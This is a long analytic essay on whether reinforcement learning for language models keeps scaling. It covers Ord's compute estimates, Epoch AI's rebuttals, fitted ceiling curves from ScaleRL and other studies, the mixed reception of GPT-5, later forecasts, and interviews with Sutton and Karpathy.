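a + b × log₁₀(compute / 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀(compute)

For the slope itself to be lower, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on. Ord accepted this and suggested one way it could happen. The average length of responses from DeepSeek's R1-Zero grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope. His estimate of a millionfold increase requires RL's slope to be a third of pretraining's, so longer responses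 would account for much but not all of the effect. Developers might reduce this effect by limiting the length of responses during training.

Counting bits also wrongly predicts which training method will work better in some experiments. A model that imitates its own successful attempts gets a signal at every token, so it should learn faster than from a single reward. Yet Yuan and colleagues found that this kind of training hardly helped with compositions of string functions, while RL helped a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, suggests that this is because the very few bits RL provides all concern success, while most of the bits in pretraining concern wording that doesn't affect whether a task succeeds.

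This is a plausible account of how RL can improve a model within a few hundred steps. It also fits OpenAI's description of o1's training as "highly data-efficient", since a method can need few problems and still use a lot of compute on each. It helps less in judging how far RL can go. The same essay accepts that RL works only when the base model already succeeds fairly often and needs only a small change. Developers therefore increasingly precede RL with mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the tasks it will face in RL.

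Ord had raised similar doubts about his own argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, partial credit can supply more than one bit, and knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. His best guess was that the lack of information would leave a model very good at the tasks developers chose for RL, but with fewer unplanned abilities than GPT-3 and GPT-4 had picked up. If so, mathematics and programming tests would be a poor way to detect the loss of breadth.

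### What the slopes leave out

OpenAI published the original o1 charts without numbers on their compute axes, so critics could easily question the slopes. The preprint partly addresses this problem by reproducing a later OpenAI version with relative values, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of 100. The argument's larger weakness is that it relies on few curves. Ord found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute gave similar gains for Claude on another AIME test and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For RL compute, he had only two charts, both from one company and about a high-school mathematics competition. He argues that other companies can't be scaling RL much better, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's. But they could have reached the same level with different base models, training problems or budgets.

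The two slopes are also not independent. If o1's responses grew longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did, part of the gain on the RL chart came from extra inference compute. The inference chart shows how much longer thinking helps a model that has already had RL, and it might help much less without RL. One commenter asked whether Grok 4 before RL would really match the finished model if it could think for 100 times as long, as the exchange rate seems to imply. He argued that RL raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking productive and said that most of RL's benefit came from this. His point was that a developer who scales RL also has to pay for the longer thinking.

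In its reply of February 2026, Epoch AI agreed that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL for tasks that a model can already solve by thinking longer. But RL also makes it possible to do some long tasks that the earlier model couldn't have done with any amount of thinking, so inference compute can't substitute for RL on those. Ord's figure of 10,000 applies only to tasks that the model could already solve by thinking longer.

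The forecast also assumes that the slope stays the same, but the slope depends on the training recipe. Epoch AI pointed to small-scale experiments in which one recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling RL's slope would halve the number of tenfold increases it needs, so the 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold and the million-fold increase would become 1,000-fold. OpenAI had little reason to look for such improvements while RL was cheap, but better training problems and algorithms become more valuable as RL gets more expensive.

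Changes in the training recipe may already have affected the data behind Ord's estimate. If OpenAI trained o3 on better problems than it used for o1, some of the improvement along the combined curve came from the problems, and compute contributed even less than Ord estimated. That would support his view that RL compute brings poor returns, but it would also make those returns a worse guide to future progress, because progress would have depended less on compute.

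### The falling price of the same result

If most of the remaining gains have to come from longer reasoning, further progress depends on what that reasoning costs. Epoch AI's main objection was that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or roughly fivefold per year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate of the general trend is a five- to tenfold drop per year.

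More RL compute is unlikely to explain all of this. By Ord's rule, using 8.6 times fewer tokens would have taken about 75 times as much RL compute. GPT-5.2's price per token suggests it is a larger model than o4-mini, which would account for some of the saving. Epoch AI also lists more concise reasoning, distillation into smaller models, more efficient software and cheaper hardware. Anthropic, for example, made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A calculation that compares only amounts of compute leaves out all of these factors.

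At Epoch AI's rates, a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer would be reversed in two to three years. In the comments on his essay, Ord had assumed that efficiency would improve about threefold per year, in which case it would take four years. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long users have to wait. Ord was also mainly concerned with the newest models, whose best answers can stay expensive even as answers at last year's level get cheaper.

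Ord doubted that users would pay for large increases in inference. Many consumers spend about a dollar a day on AI subscriptions. A thousandfold increase in inference, which he considered equivalent to one GPT generation, would bring that to $1,000 a day, and he thought most people would accept at most ten times the current price. His critic answered that a model able to finish longer tasks does more valuable work, so customers will pay more for it. Ord thought this might be true for some business uses, such as programming.

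An answer can be far too expensive for a consumer and still cost less than hiring someone to do the work. Epoch AI imagines an AI model that can rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. A tenfold yearly drop is the fast end of Epoch AI's estimate. It also warns that costs may be falling more slowly in practice than on benchmarks, because small distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

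## Measured scaling curves with a ceiling

Ord estimated how RL scales from only two charts, both from one company and both showing accuracy rising in a straight line. In the same month, October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reported a large set of training runs designed to measure how RL scales. The group, working largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The curves rise and then level off well below 100%, at heights that differ between models and training recipes.

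### A curve that levels off

Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average pass rate. They then fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point. R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the performance ceiling, the pass rate the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve climbs.

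The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. By the group's count that is as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though with newer chips and a far smaller model. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. Assuming that the model started at 30%, the formula gives these pass rates:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate (%) | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 49.2 | |
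| 25,000 | 57.7 | 8.5 |
| 50,000 | 62.1 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.7 | 1.6 |
| 200,000 | 64.3 | 0.5 |

Near the ceiling, each doubling of compute closes about 70% of the remaining gap, so increasing compute from 100,000 to a million GPU-hours would add less than one point.

### Predicting the rest of a run

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of this run and used it to predict the scores over the other 50,000. They did the same with Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, predicting its scores up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. In both cases the later scores closely followed the prediction.

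This test is weaker than it sounds because most of the improvement had already happened. In the worked example, the second half of the run added only 1.6 points, while the ceilings fitted to three repeats of a shorter run varied by up to 1.5 points either way.

Comparing the S-shaped curve with a power law gives more convincing evidence. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, which here would be R(C) = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. When the group fitted a power law to the first half of the long run, they got a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, they got 74%. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run did level off near 65%.

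The comparison also shows how much an estimated ceiling can depend on the formula. An S-shaped curve always has a ceiling, so a good fit doesn't by itself prove that one exists. The fitting procedure was also limited to ceilings between 45% and 80%. In the longest run, however, the scores themselves visibly flatten.

### What raised the ceiling

| Change | Ceiling before (%) | Ceiling after (%) |
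|---|---|---|
| More precise numbers in the model's last layer | 52 | 61 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61 | 64.5 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step instead of 768 | 61 | 64.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 64.5 | 71 |

The change in precision shows that a plateau may not be a limit of RL itself. During RL, one program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduces this mismatch. Before the group made this change, the curve seemed to show that RL could take the model no further than 52%, but that ceiling was partly due to rounding.

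Replacing DAPO's version of clipping with CISPO also raised the ceiling substantially. CISPO limits the weight of a token whose probability has moved too far, but the model still learns from that token. Other choices mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average the updates across rollouts, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalise long responses.

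The division isn't firm. The group combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. The ceilings of the resulting runs were all within about 2 points of each other, including those without the precision fix or CISPO. The precision fix still helped Scout, so a choice that seems unnecessary for one model can matter for another. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the design of the update rule among the things that mainly affect speed. It lists the training data, the quality of the answer checker and the context length among those that can move the ceiling.

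A recipe with a higher ceiling can score lower for a long time. Assuming both runs start at 30%, the fitted curves put the run with long responses at about 42% after 8,000 GPU-hours and the run with shorter responses at 58%. The run with long responses moves ahead only after about 35,000 GPU-hours, so a comparison on a small budget would favor the recipe with the lower ceiling.

Scout passed the smaller model's best result with about a sixth of the RL compute that model used. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The comparison leaves out pretraining compute, which is higher per token for Scout.

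People on both sides of the debate over whether RL is near its limits can cite this study. Every run levels off, even with the best recipe, but the level rose with a larger model, longer responses and better algorithms. The two sides' readings are compatible because Khatri and colleagues state that the formula applies to a "fixed model and training data", and developers keep changing both.

Some levelling off is to be expected under those conditions. ScaleRL drops problems once the model solves them at least 90% of the time, and problems on which every rollout fails produce no update. A model trained repeatedly on the same problems therefore has fewer and fewer left to learn from. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument from experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours. Larger compute budgets favoured more rollouts per problem, up to a point. On the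 easier of two problem sets, using more than 512 rollouts per problem brought no further benefit. The researchers compare this with training a larger network on the same data, which also eventually stops helping.

The fitted ceilings also describe only problems like those in training, since the 1,000 held-back test problems came from the same collection. Scores from the long runs also kept rising with compute on the 2024 AIME, which was not part of that collection. But runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while still improving on the held-back problems.

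### Curves that have not yet bent

Many RL runs are too short to show a ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the July 2026 study that estimated the best split of compute between pretraining and RL, mostly used small chess-playing models, which made it practical to vary both stages. The researchers pretrained the models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

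Only the smallest model in the RL comparison, with 20 million parameters, was trained long enough for its ceiling to be estimated. Most of the other runs were still on the earlier part of the curve, where each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about the same gain. Such steady gains are compatible with a ceiling and don't show how soon the curve might flatten, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis. In the worked example for ScaleRL, the curve climbs at a rate of 34 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint but only 3 points at 100,000 GPU-hours.

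In the chess experiments, the better a model had learned to predict human moves in pretraining, the higher its puzzle score after a given amount of RL. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute depended mainly on the amount of pretraining data, and was a little under 2 points larger for a model pretrained on ten times as many tokens. Pretraining also predicted the fitted ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% for the 20-million-parameter model, so the limit after RL depended partly on the base model.

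Predictions for larger models were less accurate. When the researchers used the three smaller sizes to predict results for the largest model, which had 680 million parameters, the typical error was 4.8 points. It was under 2 points when they predicted results for any of the smaller sizes from the other sizes. A language model with a billion parameters, pretrained mostly on mathematical text, showed the same general pattern.

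Chess also made it easier to see what RL changes, because each position has a limited number of legal moves. If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, as Karan and Du's sampling method does, raising the old move probabilities to a single power should reproduce the new ones. It did so only roughly, and the best power varied widely between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The share of puzzles that the larger models solved within 16 attempts hardly changed.

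In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short run is enough to tell which formula is right. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, fitted both the S-shaped curve and the straight line, and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the curve for a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the curve for one also trained on 5,000 programming problems bent towards a plateau. Predictions for mathematics were more reliable than those for coding and planning. With only one run of each kind, it is hard to say whether the programming problems caused the difference.

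Meta also reported in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that the model's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that its accuracy on held-out tasks improved smoothly. Meta concluded that RL was making the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning. The held-out result is more useful because a model can improve on its training problems partly by memorizing them. However, Meta chose these charts for a product launch, so it had little reason to show a plateau.

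### Agents that use tools

For agents, which work through a task over many steps with software tools, research in 2026 has concentrated on what training data to add. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task. An environment might be a code repository or an app, with its own tools and rules. The researchers defined the loss L as −log of the success rate, so that lower is better, and fitted

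L = L∞ + K × D^(−α)

where D is the quantity they varied, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. For an 8-billion-parameter model working with a Python interpreter, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the avoidable loss, while doubling the tasks removes 16% and doubling the attempts 7%.

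The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task tested. With few environments, adding tasks brought almost no improvement. An agent can therefore plateau because its training lacks variety, and more compute on the same environments would do little to improve it.

*CUA-Gym* (2026) gives a small example of such a ceiling rising with more training tasks. Three separate runs trained the same model to operate a computer, using 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. Runs with more tasks scored higher throughout training, and the largest showed no sign of levelling off.

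Evidence on RL for agents is still thin, partly because of the cost. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, trained 849 models at Apple and predicted results at up to 16 times the compute used to fit their scaling laws. But their models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, because RL for every setting would have been "prohibitively expensive".

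### A ceiling for the method as a whole

To establish that RL itself has a ceiling, researchers would have to show that the ceilings of individual runs stop rising. They would need a series of runs, each long enough for its curve to flatten, with steadily better base models, more varied problems and the best recipe available at the time. If the fitted ceilings went from 64% to 71%, then 73%, then 73.5%, and the remaining problems were known to be solvable, the case for a general limit would be strong.

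The choice of measure also affects whether a curve flattens. On the easiest chess puzzles, the larger models' pass rates flattened because there was little left to solve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players and have no maximum. They rated agents that play two video games and don't use language models. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and remained predictable up to 100 times the compute used to fit the curve, while the ordinary game scores were much harder to predict. In one of the games, however, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers doubt that every RL task has a scaling law.

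None of these studies shows a ceiling for RL as a method. ScaleRL compares only two models, which differ in design and pretraining as well as size. The chess study could estimate ceilings for only one model size. So far, ceilings have risen when researchers improved the model, the data or the algorithm, but nobody has pushed these improvements far enough to know whether the ceilings would keep rising. Some improvements, such as fixing a numerical mismatch, cost almost nothing, but a larger base model and more pretraining are expensive, so RL could become too expensive to scale long before anyone finds a ceiling.

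## The reception of GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and far more people judged that year's AI progress by the launch than by scaling curves. Within two weeks, critics were citing GPT-5's modest lead over existing models as evidence that larger pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains and that post-training, which includes RL, could not take its place.

### Expectations before the launch

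Some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI. They also expected it to be very large. If pretraining compute had kept growing as it had in earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised expectations further. In January 2025, he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Shortly before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. At the launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

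Gary Marcus had predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint. In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, he argued that trustworthy AI would need new architectures with explicit knowledge and models of the world at their core. He disclosed that he had taken nearly every word from an essay he published before GPT-4 came out, changing "GPT-4" to "GPT-5", to show how well the criticism had held up. But a prediction that fits both models equally well can't show whether progress slowed between them, and Marcus himself wrote that GPT-4 was widely seen as a radical advance.

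### The release and the complaints

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a system that combines a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as the default in ChatGPT. Users would no longer have to pick a model from a menu, and Fortune (2025) quoted the company's promise of "the best answer, every time".

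*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed at launch. When it sent a hard question to the fast model, the user got an answer without extended reasoning and could easily mistake it for GPT-5's best. Paying users could select GPT-5 Thinking themselves, but many first impressions came from answers for which the router had chosen the model. Marcus quickly pointed out in *GPT-5 hot take* that OpenAI's presentation included charts whose bars didn't match their numbers.

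More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored older models for paying users. The petition is poor evidence about capabilities, because GPT-4o was a chat model without reasoning training. Many of its users probably missed its conversational style. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less, which cut the rate of sycophantic replies in a targeted test from 14.5% to below 6%. The company had acknowledged that such changes can make users less satisfied.

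Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket also cut the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August from 75% to 14% within an hour. The bet was on OpenAI's lead over its competitors, which can shrink because the competitors are improving quickly.

### Newport's car and Marcus's wall

In an article for *The New Yorker* that August, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, linked the disappointment to how models were trained. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary on his website, he attributes the leaps made by GPT-3 and GPT-4 to bigger models and more pretraining text. He says that some time after GPT-4, companies found that further increases brought smaller and smaller gains, and that from about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his comparison,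 GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and the industry has since been tuning the cars it already has.

On this view, post-training raises scores on particular tasks but doesn't bring the broad gains that larger pretraining once did. Newport expected incrementally better products and asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". The summary gives no date and refers readers to the magazine for a concrete prediction about the near future.

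He gave little evidence that the gains were narrow. He quoted Marcus, who said he didn't hear many companies describe the 2025 models as much more useful than those of 2024. That was one critic's impression, given before companies had used GPT-5 for long.

The claim about the size of the gains is easier to check, because Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on it rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. So post-training seems to have sped up progress on benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only tunes existing models. Newport could reply that he would expect narrow gains to show up on benchmarks, and the index doesn't show whether the gains are narrow.

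Marcus went further than Newport in *GPT-5*, an essay published two days after the launch, calling the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He conceded that it was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his questions correctly, but listed failures in chess, basic reading and images with labelled parts. He attributed these failures, and those in Apple's puzzle experiments, to poor generalisation beyond the training data. He also cited an Arizona State University study that described chain-of-thought reasoning as a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. The study appeared in the same week as GPT-5, so it can't have tested that model.

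Marcus concluded that pure scaling was not the path to AGI and that the field should try neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He used "hitting a wall" to mean real progress in some respects and none in others, a much weaker claim than many readers took from it. In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, he reported that the essay had drawn over 163,000 views and noted with satisfaction that *The New Yorker* had sided with him.

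### Better than GPT-4 or better than o3

Whether GPT-5 looked like a large advance depended on what people compared it with. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 94.6% without tools, against 88.9% for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. On a test of 30 problems, that difference is fewer than two correct answers on average. GPT-5 made about half as many mistakes, but the test couldn't have shown a large gain in score because o3 was already close to 100%.

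GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Grok 4 stayed ahead of it on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *GPT-5*, a review by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, described a consensus among experienced testers that the model was an incremental improvement, and reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt saw no noticeable progress in mathematics. The clearest gains over o3 were in efficiency and accuracy. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-5 did better than o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, and its responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error.

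GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the natural baseline for judging whether a new GPT generation still improves as much as earlier ones did. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The comparison is loose because most tests that GPT-3 could partly solve had become too easy by 2025, so the two gains had to be measured on different benchmarks. Epoch AI also looked for well-known tests on which the older model in each pair had struggled, which leave the most room for improvement.

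The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, avoids some of these problems. The independent evaluator METR estimates it mainly from software tasks, and measures length by the time a skilled person needs. METR put GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. Epoch AI calculated a 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Dividing the time between releases by the number of doublings gives a rate for each step:

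| Step | Months between releases | Growth in time horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33 | 36-fold | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 25-fold | 6.2 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 1.5-fold | 6.5 |

By this measure, GPT-5 kept to the existing pace of progress, arriving less than four months after o3 with about four months' worth of improvement. The last row is the least certain, because estimates for single models are imprecise. When METR tested a later version, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and again called the improvement on-trend.

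This is decent evidence against a plateau, but only for software tasks, where post-training works best. It also counts against the most optimistic forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably strong arguments that a large increase in RL could bring 8-hour time horizons by then. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but that much more RL had not produced a very large jump.

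Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* attributes the claim that AI had hit a wall to people's expectations. GPT-4 had turned a curiosity into something companies could build products on, and people expected GPT-5 to bring a similar change. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 in between, so regular users had already seen most of the improvement in smaller steps.

### A smaller training run than the one before

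GPT-5 was also a bad test of whether scaling still works, because OpenAI probably didn't scale up training compute. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, because OpenAI had put more post-training into a smaller model.

Epoch AI illustrates the reason with round numbers. In its example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would give equal overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The exact saving is uncertain and varies between benchmarks, but if the estimate is roughly right, post-training produced gains that had previously required a tenfold increase in pretraining. Newport argued that this kind of substitution hadn't happened.

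A test of whether larger pretraining still helps would compare a small and a large base model after the same post-training. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 don't provide that test, because GPT-5 had a smaller training run and, unlike GPT-4.5, had reasoning training. OpenAI never released a model of GPT-4.5's size with GPT-5's post-training. In Epoch AI's view, competition left OpenAI little time to build one, since Anthropic was ahead in coding.

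GPT-4.5 is better evidence for Newport's argument than GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built GPT-4.5 intending to call it GPT-5, and Josh You told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude Sonnet 3.6, "a big disaster". But a model can perform worse than a better-trained competitor even if larger pretraining still works.

The launch is slightly better evidence about post-training, which OpenAI did increase. Epoch AI believes the company increased it as much as its data, experiments and deadline allowed. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the increase, so outsiders can't tell whether the modest gain over o3 came from poor returns or from a modest increase. The company had disclosed so little that an article from the University of Edinburgh speculated that GPT-5 Thinking might be just a way of querying existing models repeatedly.

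Epoch AI inferred its estimate from outside OpenAI, and the estimate covers only the final training run. Total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. At the launch, Altman said that OpenAI saw "orders of magnitude more gains in front of us", according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), and that reaching them would take investment "at an eye-watering rate", for which he was then raising money.

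### The predictions by December 2026

The answer to Newport's question was no. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI forecasting, compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd says his own March 2025 forecasts also underestimated progress.

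Newport has shifted his attention from how good the models are to what people can do with them. *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* argues that AI agents failed to live up to their promise. ChatGPT Agent, for example, spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Newport makes an exception for programming, saying that tools such as Claude Code had no equivalent in other kinds of work. By June 2026, in the podcast episode *Is AI About to "Eat Everything"?*, he was disputing what METR's time horizon chart means. He does not withdraw the 2025 argument in either piece.

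In August 2025, Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would probably not stay ahead of its competitors for more than a couple of months. This forecast was about competition and was compatible with rapid progress. In his list of predictions for 2026, he said that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 and that people would remember 2025 as the peak of a bubble. By his own scoring, sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct.

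The AGI prediction has another year to run, and its outcome may depend on how AGI is defined. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, made claims about it being AGI, which Marcus (2026) disputed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. But Marcus accepted reports that the model was "a genuine advance", and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that it wrote down symbolic models of the puzzle worlds it was exploring.

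Astra's success only partly vindicates Marcus. It supports his long-held view that AI needs explicit models of the world, but he had recommended such models as an alternative to scaling up language models, and Astra, which builds them, came from a company known for scaling. It is unknown how much of the success came from scale, RL or some new component, and Marcus complained that OpenAI had explained too little. He made the same complaint about the company's mathematical results a month later. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI or a clever trick with no use outside mathematics.

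In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it had relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Few other fields have anything like that. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't carry over to much else.

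Marcus therefore hasn't given up his central claim about generalisation, but he now applies it to far more capable systems. More of his case is now financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) points to high training costs, scarce profits and unreliable products, and says that even if the models are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the investment. He has made the financial argument since 2023, and it could prove right even if post-training keeps working.

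## What Sutton, Karpathy and Sutskever said in late 2025

Between September and November 2025, three researchers who had helped to build modern AI gave long interviews to Dwarkesh Patel. All three doubted, for different reasons, that current training methods would lead to general intelligence, though none claimed that RL had stopped raising benchmark scores. Richard Sutton thought that language models were the wrong place to start. Andrej Karpathy accepted language models as a starting point but found their training crude. Ilya Sutskever thought that models learn too narrowly from what they are trained on.

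### Sutton on goals and experience

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL. In the interview, which Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. He argues that predicting the next token isn't a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world. In his view, a record of what people wrote also gives the model no standard for what it should write. Sutton therefore rejects the common view that pretraining supplies useful prior knowledge. He regards prior knowledge as a first guess at the truth, which a system needs some way to check.

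He makes a similar point about surprise. A language model can answer if asked how a user will reply, but its parameters stay the same when the reply turns out differently. An animal would learn from the mismatch.

Patel objected that RL on top of a language model gives it the goal it was missing. He argued that models had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they presumably had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics closer to planning, whereas an agent in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

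This is a large concession, because much of Sutton's case applies only to base models. RLVR provides both a reward and a right answer, and an agent that practises fixing software also sees consequences when its tests pass or fail. Sutton's two remaining objections are that human text is a bad starting point and that learning stops once the developer releases the model.

He bases the first on his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but that in practice it always had been, because researchers got locked into it. His example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human games and surpassed its predecessor AlphaGo.

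Games suit RL because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. Karpathy described a harder case from OpenAI's early Universe project, where he worked on an agent meant to learn to use web pages by pressing keys and clicking the mouse. The agent earned rewards too rarely to learn. If a task takes ten correct key presses in a row and there are 30 keys, random pressing succeeds about once in 590 trillion attempts. Karpathy concluded that the language model has to come first. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports that conclusion, since its base model already solved some AIME problems before RL began.

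Sutton's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the world is too big for anyone to teach a model everything in advance. An employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and in his view a machine should store such lessons in its weights as it works. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a discussion of the interview, includes the reply that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model within it doesn't keep changing. A model that keeps good notes might be enough for some jobs, though nobody knows how many.

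As an alternative, Sutton described an agent with a value function, which continually estimates how well things are going. In chess, taking an opponent's piece raises the estimated chance of winning, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. A founder whose company may take ten years to pay off could learn from small signs of progress in the same way. Patel asked whether rewards carry enough information for an agent to learn so much, a concern also raised by Ord's calculation of bits per attempt. Sutton answered that the agent would learn mostly from its sensations, by predicting what follows each action.

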